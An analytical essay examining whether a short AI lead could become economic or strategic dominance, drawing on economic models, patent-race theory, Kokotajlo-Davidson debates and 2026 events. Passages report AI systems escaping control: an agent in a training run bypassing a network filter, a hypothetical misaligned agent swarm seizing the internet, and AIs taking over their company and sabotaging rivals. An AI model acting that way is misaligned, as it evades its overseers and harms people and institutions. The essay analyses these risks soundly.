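The most detailed attempt to find out when such loops run away is a study for the research organisation RAND by Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*. It models a leader and a follower, each an economic bloc such as a country or an alliance, and assumes that AI can do any job a person can. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, in how widely they use it and in their hardware. Copying and investment by the follower tend to close these gaps. Three kinds of feedback can widen them:

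- Better AI speeds up AI research, as in an intelligence explosion.
- Wider use produces experience that improves the AI, and better AI spreads further through the economy.
- Higher income pays for more hardware, which allows wider use and so produces more experience.

The hardware loop keeps widening the gap if it is strong enough to outweigh catch-up. When hardware limits the use of AI and other investment adjusts quickly, this happens if βμ > a(b − μ). Here β is how much wider use improves the technology, μ is how strongly extra income raises hardware investment, and a and b are the yearly rates at which the technology and hardware gaps would close on their own.

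Suppose both gaps would otherwise close at 20% a year. At the top of Sytsma's range for μ, a wartime level of investment of about 10% of national income, the loop can keep widening the lead only if β exceeds 0.2. This means that a 10% advantage in use has to add more than two percentage points a year to the leader's technological advantage. At the bottom of the range, close to what the world spends on cloud computing today, β would have to exceed 13. Sytsma never sets β above 1, so the loop can't keep widening the lead at that level of investment.

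Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with randomly chosen values. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months, and investment responded either quickly or slowly to differences in productivity. The leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in roughly 40% to 60% of runs, depending on these settings. If the two started with equal incomes, the leader would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years to get that far ahead.

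With a six-month head start, the share was 52.8% when investment responded quickly and 44.8% when it responded slowly. With a head start four times as long, the shares were 62.0% and 58.4%. Sytsma's six months is the period in which the leader has an outside advantage, which then fades, rather than a calendar lead. At the highest setting, that advantage alone would make the leader's technology about 65% better than the follower's after six months.

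These percentages are shares of the assumptions that Sytsma sampled, not probabilities. The most important assumption is whether a lead in technology leads to further gains. Sytsma drew its value evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five eighths of the runs contained an intelligence explosion from the outset. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 were among these. The other 82 reached it by accumulation alone, 80 through the hardware loop and two through the loop between use and quality.

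About 1,500 runs would have had no intelligence explosion, and accumulation alone produced a hundredfold gap in only about 5% of them, compared with about 78% of the runs with an explosion. If Sytsma had included an explosion in a quarter of the runs, the overall share would have been just under 25% instead of 51%. The strength of the data loop is also largely guesswork, since Sytsma says it has no empirical precedent.

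Even the successful runs took years to reach a hundredfold gap. Sytsma's shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, puts the median at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, which is 29 times as long as a six-month lead. The fastest runs with an explosion took about three years.

Competition between companies could be faster than this, because labs put far more of their income into hardware than countries do. Anthropic's compute spending, for example, is more than half its revenue. But a company's rivals can hire its staff and rent the same chips, which a rival bloc may be unable to do. The model has only one follower, so it can't show whether two or three labs would stay close while others dropped out.

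Sytsma also tested whether the follower could still act once the leader's income was five times its own. A strong package of measures to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12% with one. A lagging company can't impose such measures on a competitor, though a government could. If a lead widens through money and customers, there should be years to respond.

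### When a rival gives up

A leader could also end up alone because its rivals decide that competing isn't worthwhile. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (1983) that even a tiny head start can make a rival quit a patent race.

In the simplest case, two firms compete for the same patent, and the research would be profitable for one firm but not for two. A firm's chance of success rises with its experience, and the firm that starts first always has more. If both continue, the leader is the first to reach the point where continuing is profitable whatever the other firm does. The leader won't quit after that, so the follower can expect only to lose money. The follower foresees this and quits at the start, even though it might have won with luck.

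The result changes if the follower can leapfrog the leader. It can do this by luck, if it makes a necessary early discovery first. It then becomes the favourite, and the old leader may quit. The follower can also leapfrog by speeding up before the leader notices.

Suppose two labs are racing for a prize worth $100 billion. The leader needs one more step to finish, and the follower needs two. In each period a lab can take one step for $10 billion or two steps for $30 billion, and it sees its rival's choice only when the period ends. If both labs finish in the same period, the one that has gone further wins. If they have gone equally far, each has an even chance of winning.

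If the follower takes two steps while the leader takes one, they tie, and the follower has paid $30 billion for a prize worth $50 billion on average. If the leader also takes two, the follower loses its $30 billion. In equilibrium, both labs randomize. The leader takes the cheaper single step 60% of the time, which makes the follower break even on average when it takes two steps. The follower quits 60% of the time and takes two steps otherwise, so it wins the prize 12% of the time.

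A follower that needs three steps can't catch up before the leader finishes, so it would quit even for a bigger prize. If the leader could see the follower speeding up and respond at once, even a follower one step behind would quit.

In this game a follower can make up one period of the leader's normal progress without the leader noticing. If labs learned of one another's progress after three months, a rival working at double speed could make up a three-month lead unnoticed, but not a six-month one. Under these assumptions, a six-month lead would end the race.

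The assumptions don't describe AI labs well so far. Google stayed in the race when its public models were eight months behind, and Meta did so at 19 months. One reason is that second place is also worth money. If it were worth $40 billion in the example, a follower three steps from the end could take them one at a time for a total of $30 billion and still make a profit. Google and Meta also use AI in their other businesses, so they don't need to win a prize to justify the cost.

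Labs have also leapfrogged one another repeatedly, and a new method such as reasoning gives a follower another chance to move ahead. They can't watch one another closely, since their strongest models are often internal. Fudenberg and colleagues found that the longer competitors take to learn of each other's progress, the larger the lead a follower will still try to make up. A lab that hides how far ahead it is may therefore keep its rivals competing.

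Trailing labs would have more reason to quit if they expected an intelligence explosion soon. The first lab to finish might then take nearly everything, and a follower without automated research would have little hope of leapfrogging it. Even then, a rival would quit only if it knew it was too far behind and its backers cared mainly about profit. A government that feared being dominated might keep funding a lab even if it expected that lab to lose.

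### Prices and customers in 2026

At the start of 2026, Anthropic had the advantages that should set off both loops. OpenRouter, a company that gives developers access to many models, looked at about 120,000 businesses that used Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic then received three quarters of what they spent on the two labs, but by September the split was roughly even. The payments company Ramp found that its customers briefly spent more on OpenAI than on Anthropic that month, for the first time since December, before Anthropic regained a narrow lead.

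Hindustan Times reports that demand for Anthropic's coding tool in the spring caused frequent outages and a shortage of computing power. A lab can gain customers much faster than it can add chips, and customers it can't serve well may go elsewhere. Some users also disliked the safety restrictions on Fable 5, a problem that is likely to be worst for whichever lab has the most powerful model.

OpenAI competed on price, releasing GPT-5.6 in three versions and soon cutting the price of the cheapest, Luna, by 80% and of the middle one, Terra, by 20%. Retool's chief executive called GPT-5.6 the main reason the company now mostly uses OpenAI, and estimated that it spends about 20% less as a result. The head of Reevo, which sells AI software for sales teams, was moving work to OpenAI partly to depend less on any one supplier. Anthropic responded in late September with its cheaper Claude 5.5 models.

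The OpenRouter and Ramp figures show that Anthropic's early advantage with their customers wasn't self-reinforcing. Those customers include many young technology companies, which can change models more easily than a bank or a hospital. The figures don't show that Anthropic has lost its lead in the market as a whole, and its total revenue in the third quarter was still well above OpenAI's.

Cheap open models put further pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic. Businesses now use software that sends easy work to a cheap model and only hard work to Claude or ChatGPT. Executives said this could cut the cost of some tasks by up to 95%, according to Hindustan Times' *The AI Price War Is Here, Piling Pressure on OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Detail, a startup that finds software bugs, moved 90% of its work from Claude and Gemini to custom models and the Chinese GLM family.

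On the developer platform Vercel, DeepSeek's share of AI use rose from 1% in April to 17% in May. Its share of spending was probably much smaller. If its model cost a twentieth as much as the others, 17% of use would be about 1% of spending. Still, open models can now do more valuable work. Cloutier and colleagues argue that almost nobody used DeepSeek's R1 for such work in early 2025, whereas GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune.

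A price war weakens the leader's revenue loop, but it can hurt followers more. After an 80% price cut, a lab has to sell five times as much to earn the same revenue, and it needs enough chips to do so. OpenAI thought it could win a price war because it had secured computing power at far lower prices than were available in June. That advantage comes from buying chips early, so it can help a lab whose model isn't the best. A lab with neither cheap chips nor rich backers could lose the income it needs for its next model.

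### Diminishing returns to compute

Even if a leader turns its revenue into more chips, each increase in compute may improve its models by less than the last. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) argues that this will eventually make the models of poor and rich developers perform similarly. The paper compares a leading lab with a "meek" developer that never spends more than $1,000 on training a model. Each year, better hardware and algorithms give both 3.9 times as much effective compute for the same money, and the leading lab also multiplies its spending by about 3.6.

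Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by a model's error in predicting text. In the scaling law they use, this error is 1070 × C^(−0.155) + 1.7, where C is effective compute. Adding compute shrinks the first term ever more slowly and never removes the 1.7. By this formula, the gap between the two developers grows for a little over three years, to about 24% of the removable error they both started with. It then falls to 10% by year ten and 1.4% by year 20. In year ten, the leading lab is spending more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer for a fairly small advantage in prediction.

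The timing is uncertain, because under an older estimate of the scaling law, the gap doesn't peak for about ten years. The argument also depends on the poorer developer getting every improvement in algorithms, which a secretive leader could prevent. Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether the argument applies to models that learn from reinforcement learning or from data they generate, because these models are no longer just approaching the limit of predicting human text. They add that in a direct contest, a small difference in skill can decide who wins.

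A later paper from the same group, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that the conclusion depends on what people want from AI. It proves that the gap eventually closes on any measure with an upper limit, such as the percentage of correct answers. The gap usually lasts or grows on measures without a limit, such as the length of task a model can complete.

A follower six months behind, with a seventh of the leader's effective compute, would have about 35% more removable error under the scaling law above. Suppose the leader makes a mistake on 1% of the steps in a task, and the follower on 1.35%. On a ten-step task, the leader succeeds 90% of the time and the follower 87%. Once both make a tenth as many mistakes, the leader succeeds 99.0% of the time and the follower 98.7%, and few customers would pay extra for the difference.

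But the gap grows when measured by the longest task each model can finish half the time. At first, that is about 69 steps for the leader's model and 51 for the follower's. When both make a tenth as many mistakes, it is about 690 and 510, so the gap has grown from 18 steps to 180. A customer who wants short, routine work will soon be happy with the cheaper model, as Detail was. One who wants an AI to complete whole projects may keep paying more for the leader's.

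The revenue loop is therefore strongest where customers always want more capability, and weakest where they only need a model that is good enough. In the extreme case, contracts go to whichever model is best, so a leader with a tiny advantage can win all the revenue even while the gap in test scores is closing.

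## When a capability gap becomes dominance

A lab could have far better AI than anyone else and still have to obey the courts, pay taxes and buy its chips from other companies. The fifth premise of the argument for dominance is that such a gap gives the lab power that rival labs and governments together can't check.

### From the best model to a decisive strategic advantage

A lab can lead in four ways, each stronger than the last. The weakest is having the best model. A lab with a monopoly at the frontier has no close rival. An economically dominant lab produces more than the rest of the world combined, and one with a decisive strategic advantage could impose its will on everyone else. A lab can have any of the first three without having the next.

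Anthropic had the best model when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but OpenAI matched it 16 days later. OpenAI came closest to a monopoly at the frontier in 2023, when no other lab had matched GPT-4. At the end of that year it was earning about $2 billion a year in a world economy of roughly $100 trillion.

No company has come near economic dominance, but some countries are far richer than their adversaries. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, points out that the American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's. The United States still can't impose its will on either, because both have nuclear weapons.

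A lab or state might also gain a decisive strategic advantage without economic dominance, for example by finding a way to disable its rivals' weapons. Kokotajlo notes in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that the holder of such an advantage could be too cautious or too ethical to use it, or could try and fail.

### The 30-year argument

In a 2019 post for AI Impacts, Kokotajlo starts from military history to argue that a short lead could be enough for dominance. He borrows the Elo rating from chess, in which a player rated 400 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 91%. He thinks that several times in the past 300 years, the strongest state would have had at least a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 30 years earlier. One of his examples is Germany in 1939 against the whole world of 1910. He also notes that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets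 of 1850 obsolete by 1860.

If AI brings progress like the Industrial Revolution's but 10 to 100 times faster, 30 years of it will fit into 0.3 to 3 years. Kokotajlo concludes that a lead of that length would probably be decisive. Six months is near the bottom of that range, and equals 30 years of industrial-era progress only if AI makes progress 60 times as fast. The speed-up would also have to extend to weapons and factories, since better AI software alone doesn't build ships.

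No country got 30 years ahead of all the others during the Industrial Revolution. Britain passed laws to keep its new machinery at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. Kokotajlo thinks a single AI project would leak much less than a whole economy, though he later accepted that leads also shrink when everyone's research speeds up.

His naval example shows that new ships beat old ones, but not that only one country would have them. Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, the battleship that made all earlier ones obsolete, in December 1906. Germany had shipyards too, and commissioned its first such ship less than three years later.

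The analogy also fits states better than companies. A commenter on the original post pointed out that one company being far ahead is like sending a single company back in time, not a country. Germany sent back from 1939 to 1909 would arrive with its air force already built. An aircraft maker sent back alone would know how to build fighters that nobody could shoot down, but it would have trouble finding enough aluminium, suitable fuel and trained pilots, and its host government could take it over as soon as the first plane flew.

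Paul Christiano made a similar distinction between major powers and companies. In a comment that Kokotajlo quotes in his review, Christiano agreed that a major power could pull ahead in technology and "eventually be able to win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He didn't think the same of companies, arguing that a project with more computing power than everyone else combined would already account for a large share of the world's spending and would be more like a coalition of states than a company.

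Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company using advanced AI to take over the American government through lobbying, activism and "some skullduggery", rather than by fighting it. He also usually assumed that AIs the company had built or bought would already have taken over the company.

History offers some support to both of them. The East India Company was far stronger than the states it conquered, and it took much of India with its own army, so a company can dominate a country. But it was never stronger than Britain, whose Parliament began to regulate it in 1773 and whose government took over its territories in 1858.

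### How a country could outgrow the rest

A country might also become dominant without attacking anyone, a possibility Davidson examines in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* Once AI and robots can do all the work, an economy can use its output to build more workers, so the largest economy may grow fastest and pull further ahead.

Trade makes this harder, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. If the United States has 25% of world output and everyone else trades with one another, the other 75% outgrows it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest alone. Davidson finds this plausible for the United States if it leads in AI. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise, taking the ratio of American to foreign output from 1:3 to 8:3, would give the United States about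 70% of world output. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would hurt every country, including the leading one. In Davidson's example, output everywhere temporarily falls by two-thirds. The leading country would still have more than half of the world's remaining output, and with output doubling every year or faster, it would soon recover. Threatening to cut off trade might be enough, since other countries would accept worse terms of trade to avoid the damage.

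Davidson is most troubled by diffusion. Most of the world's factories, raw materials and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would compete to help, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. The technology would spread with the robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban very profitable sales. Davidson thinks it might do so as part of an alliance against authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power in the United States.

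An alliance might also hesitate to shut out other economies because its members could later do the same to each other. If 51 of 100 equal economies shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later shut out the remaining 25. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop regions from breaking away.

Davidson thinks a leader could make a temporary economic lead permanent by taking resources in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest would be very hard to overtake.

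### Whether a company could do the same in six months

A company could refuse every sale that might help its rivals, while a country's companies compete to make such sales. The company's main difficulty is that it would start with very little physical capital (machines, factories and buildings). Davidson's essay puts the world's stock at about $400 trillion. Suppose a company has a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, and expects a rival to catch up in nine months. To exceed the world's current stock by then, its capital would have to double about once a month, because nine doublings turn $1 trillion into $512 trillion.

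If the company has only six months, it needs to double its physical capital every three weeks. Davidson estimates that soon after AI can do all human work, physical capital might double in about a year. At that rate, $1 trillion would grow to only $1.4 trillion in six months.

Davidson later decided that the count should start at the end of the software explosion. By then the leader would have much better AI and would have had longer to experiment with robots. It would still have to get ahead in manufacturing before its rivals reached the same level of AI. If the rivals had more factories at that point, they would build more, learn more from building, and pull ahead.

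In the scenario Davidson then considered most plausible, the leading company has a six-month lead and $250 billion of physical capital, which doubles in a month at first and faster later. To pass $400 trillion within six months, each doubling would have to take about 13% less time than the one before. The starting sum is realistic, as Alphabet expects to invest about $200 billion this year. Monthly doubling is much harder to believe. Davidson still thought the company would probably fail, though he found its success more plausible than before.

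Kokotajlo was more confident, he told Davidson in the comments under the essay. He thought a company six months ahead in an explosion like the one in *AI 2027* could outgrow the rest of the world by trading with it. The company would sell drugs, software and entertainment designed by superintelligent AI, and spend the money on materials and labour for its own robot economy.

Kokotajlo and Davidson disagreed about how fast industry could grow. Kokotajlo expected the software and industrial explosions to overlap, so that the leader would have advanced robot factories by the time a rival had comparable AI. He also saw a chance of between 5% and 50% that growth would be faster still, with AIs designing microscopic machines and developing them within three months by running experiments in thousands of laboratories. Davidson also put the chance of this above 5%, but thought it was hard to know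 whether physical capital would double even every three months so soon after a software explosion.

Davidson also thought some suppliers could demand a large share of the profits. His main example was ASML, the Dutch company that is the only commercial supplier of the machines that print the most advanced chips. ASML could reject a bad offer, wait six months and sell to the second lab. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of those chips, has a similar but weaker position.

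Kokotajlo replied that the leader could hack ASML, buy it, bribe its staff, or pay its suppliers and build the machines itself in less than six months. Davidson doubted that hacking would work, because such companies keep important knowledge on offline computers and in their employees' heads. He also argued that going to the suppliers would take many months, since ASML built its factories from years of their output. Davidson's argument is stronger for a six-month lead, because a delay of even three or four months would use up at least half of it.

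Davidson argued that taxes would spread the gains further. Robots made in Germany, for example, would add to German output, which the German government could tax. He thought countries could spend this revenue on advanced AI and machines of their own. Kokotajlo agreed that countries would collect a lot of revenue, but replied that a company with the only superintelligence would keep its best technology for itself and sell them something worse.

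Kokotajlo's most important point was that the leader's AIs would look for ways to slow its rivals down. The company might break the law to do this if it thought it could get away with it. It might also persuade the government to combine all the labs' chips in one project to beat China, with its own AI and executives in charge. Davidson considered sabotage Kokotajlo's strongest argument. If sabotage kept rivals from building superintelligence for years, ASML could no longer wait for a better offer.

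By the end, Davidson and Kokotajlo agreed that a leader would outgrow the world if it controlled more than half of all useful physical capital before others caught up. Davidson listed the main remaining cruxes:

- how large the software explosion would be
- how fast industry could grow as it ended
- how long the leader would be the only one with superintelligence
- whether the leader could keep nearly all the gains from trading with companies such as ASML

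A lab with a six-month lead would have about six months before its rivals matched its current capabilities, unless it could hold them back. The economic argument for dominance therefore depends on either factories and robots that double every few weeks or successful sabotage of rivals.

### Weapons and nuclear deterrence

A leader that couldn't outgrow its rivals might try to overpower them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that a small lead would be enough. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, where an actor with level-30 AI might be able to dominate one with level-15 AI even if a one-level lead is never enough. If they are right, a six-month lead would be decisive only if AI advanced many levels in that time.

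Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies. On this view, military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI might design a much better drone in a day, but a factory would still have to make a million of them, and robotics has advanced slowly.

The early years of the atomic bomb show how much numbers can matter. The United States alone had the bomb for 49 months, but it had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948. The United States didn't prevent the Soviet Union from building its own. American leaders also didn't want another war, so the case doesn't show what a more ruthless government could have done.

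Hacking needs no factories, so it could turn a software lead into power much faster. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that he thought such an incident could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That would be a disaster, but it is less than 1% of the world's annual output. An attack on that scale wouldn't give a lab control of a country, but it might disable rival labs' data centres and so extend the leader's time alone at the frontier.

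To dominate a nuclear-armed state, a leading country would have to destroy or intercept nearly all its warheads. If a defence stopped 99% of 1,500 warheads, 15 would still get through. Winter-Levy therefore argued, in an exchange with Davidson, that even explosive economic growth would give a country little power over nuclear-armed opponents. Davidson conceded that his essay should have dealt with this, but he thought a country with such a large technological lead would probably find a way to prevent retaliation eventually.

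Leopold Aschenbrenner is more confident. Amadori and colleagues quote his prediction that the military advantage from superintelligence would be "decisive even against nuclear deterrents". One of his reasons is that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. A leader could build that many within six months only if industry grew as fast as Kokotajlo thinks possible.

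Better intelligence could weaken nuclear deterrence without new factories. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think AI could help locate nuclear submarines and missiles, and autonomous weapons might attack command centres. But an attacker would have to be almost certain of finding every submarine. A government that feared losing its weapons might also put them on high alert, which would make nuclear war more likely.

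A rival could also close the gap by stealing the leader's model. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale, and only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think a lab is very unlikely to reach level four or five within a few months. They admit that none of their objections is conclusive, since AI might also improve security.

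They add that a company can't have a decisive strategic advantage if it loses control of its AI. A fast explosion gives the company's staff less time to check each new system, so the conditions that would create the largest gap also make it more likely that no human controls the result.

### Governments, coalitions and sabotage

The American government could stop an American lab by seizing its data centres or ordering it to shut them down. Davidson thinks the government would have strong national security reasons to do so if a company's growing industrial power could become military power. But officials would need to know what was happening, and the labs keep their strongest models internal.

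Amodei proposed that independent evaluators get the same access to labs that employees have, and Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised this. Such evaluators could warn outsiders that one lab was getting far ahead of the others. OpenAI also wants Congress to set mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. Until then, it supports state laws, including a California bill on independent safety assessments. Rules could prevent a lab from secretly automating all its research, but only if regulators could act within the few months available. A lab that had captured the government, as Kokotajlo fears, would face no such check.

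Rival labs could catch up with the leader by pooling their chips, but only if the explosion is slow. If OpenAI were the leader, the four other labs in Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 would together have about 2.5 times as many chips. Suppose they pool these chips and automate their research six months after OpenAI. If research speed is proportional to the number of chips, they catch up if OpenAI's explosion lasts at least ten months. If speed rises only with the square root of compute, the explosion has to last at least 16 months. With Anthropic in the lead, the figures are about eight and 12 months, because Anthropic has fewer chips.

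In the 2019 post, Kokotajlo doubted that rivals would form a coalition. He thought AI research depended on a small number of talented people talking face to face, so sharing it would be harder than organising a trade embargo. A large coalition would also leak, so the leader could use the coalition's discoveries while keeping its own secret. Hoarding discoveries costs revenue, as Christiano objected, but Kokotajlo thought a leader could live on investors' money for a few years, which is much longer than a six-month lead requires. He expected any alliances to produce two or three blocs of almost equal strength, which would still be a multipolar outcome.

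A government that couldn't catch up might threaten to wreck the leader's project. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues call this "mutually assured AI malfunction", by analogy with nuclear deterrence. Each state would know that trying to build superintelligence would provoke covert sabotage, then cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats could slow AI development for a while but not stop it permanently. Better algorithms and chips would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary, leaving no obvious target. If labs became very good at stopping spies and hackers, missiles would be the only credible threat left. A government might then fire at a data centre because it wrongly believed a rival was about to succeed. A six-month lead makes such mistakes more likely, because the government has to discover the danger, judge it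 and act before the lead becomes decisive.

### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can also use its lead to slow down and make its AI safer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), and its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. It was responding to its agents' attacks on outside systems and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. The company wrote that tighter security had brought "great cost and delays". It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

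In September, an agent in a training run found a gap in OpenAI's network filter and reached a public chatbot on the internet. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. Even if both pauses had stopped all of OpenAI's research, the company would have lost about 25 days, or a seventh of a six-month lead.

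Anthropic didn't pause, arguing that its safeguards already prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Although OpenAI did pause, its best public model was level with Anthropic's by late November. A lab can evidently take short breaks and stay at the frontier, although outsiders can't tell how much progress OpenAI lost on its internal models.

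Amodei wrote on 12 September that an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if labs used it to improve alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. A lab with a six-month lead can't create that delay without its followers' cooperation, because a rival that kept working would probably catch up sooner.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Amodei's plan for slowing AI development. After giving evaluators access, labs in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on progress, with government help if necessary. They would then seek agreement with authoritarian governments, which Amodei admitted would be much harder. He also suggested a possible limit on how quickly AI improves AI.

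Elon Musk supported Amodei but thought research itself was unlikely to slow down. He suggested that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public. That might prevent misuse by customers, but it wouldn't reduce the leader's advantage over other labs and would make that advantage harder for outsiders to see.

The AI Futures Project recommends a much longer delay in *AI 2040: Plan A*. In this scenario, which is not a forecast, the American and Chinese governments postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. A commenter asked what would happen if researchers found an algorithm efficient enough for either government to run superintelligent AI in secret. Both could then cheat, and they would have more reason to if they believed that a six-month lead was decisive, so that belief makes an agreement both more valuable and harder to keep.

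### Equal labs that depend on one government or one chipmaker

One actor can become dominant even if several labs remain competitive. Suppose four American labs stay level throughout an intelligence explosion, while the best Chinese lab is seven months behind. Customers would have four suppliers, and no lab could dictate terms to the others. But the American government could order all four to work for it, and would then have their full lead over every other country. Christiano's doubts about companies wouldn't apply to the government, because he accepted that a major state could pull ahead and win a war.

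The labs' competition for customers wouldn't protect anyone from that government, but courts, elections, officials who refused illegal orders and other countries' nuclear weapons might. Davidson worries that a small group could seize power and use obedient AIs to run the government and much of the economy, so that it needed far fewer people to cooperate. For the rest of the world, four equal labs under such a group's control would be little different from one.

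Suppose equally good labs are spread across several countries but all rely on TSMC to make their chips. TSMC has no frontier model, but it could decide which labs keep up. A lab it cut off would keep its existing chips. If its rivals' computing power grew 2.5-fold a year, the lab would have 63% as much computing power as each rival after six months and 40% after a year. That would gradually make it uncompetitive if progress depended on new hardware. The cutoff would matter much less in a software explosion lasting a few months.

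TSMC would struggle to turn this power into control over the labs or their governments. It needs ASML's machines and its customers' orders, and it must obey Taiwan's government. It also has a commercial reason to supply several labs, since a single remaining customer could demand lower prices. The labs would be in more danger if a government took control of TSMC's output, or if the leading lab used its investors' money to buy most of the chips before its rivals could.
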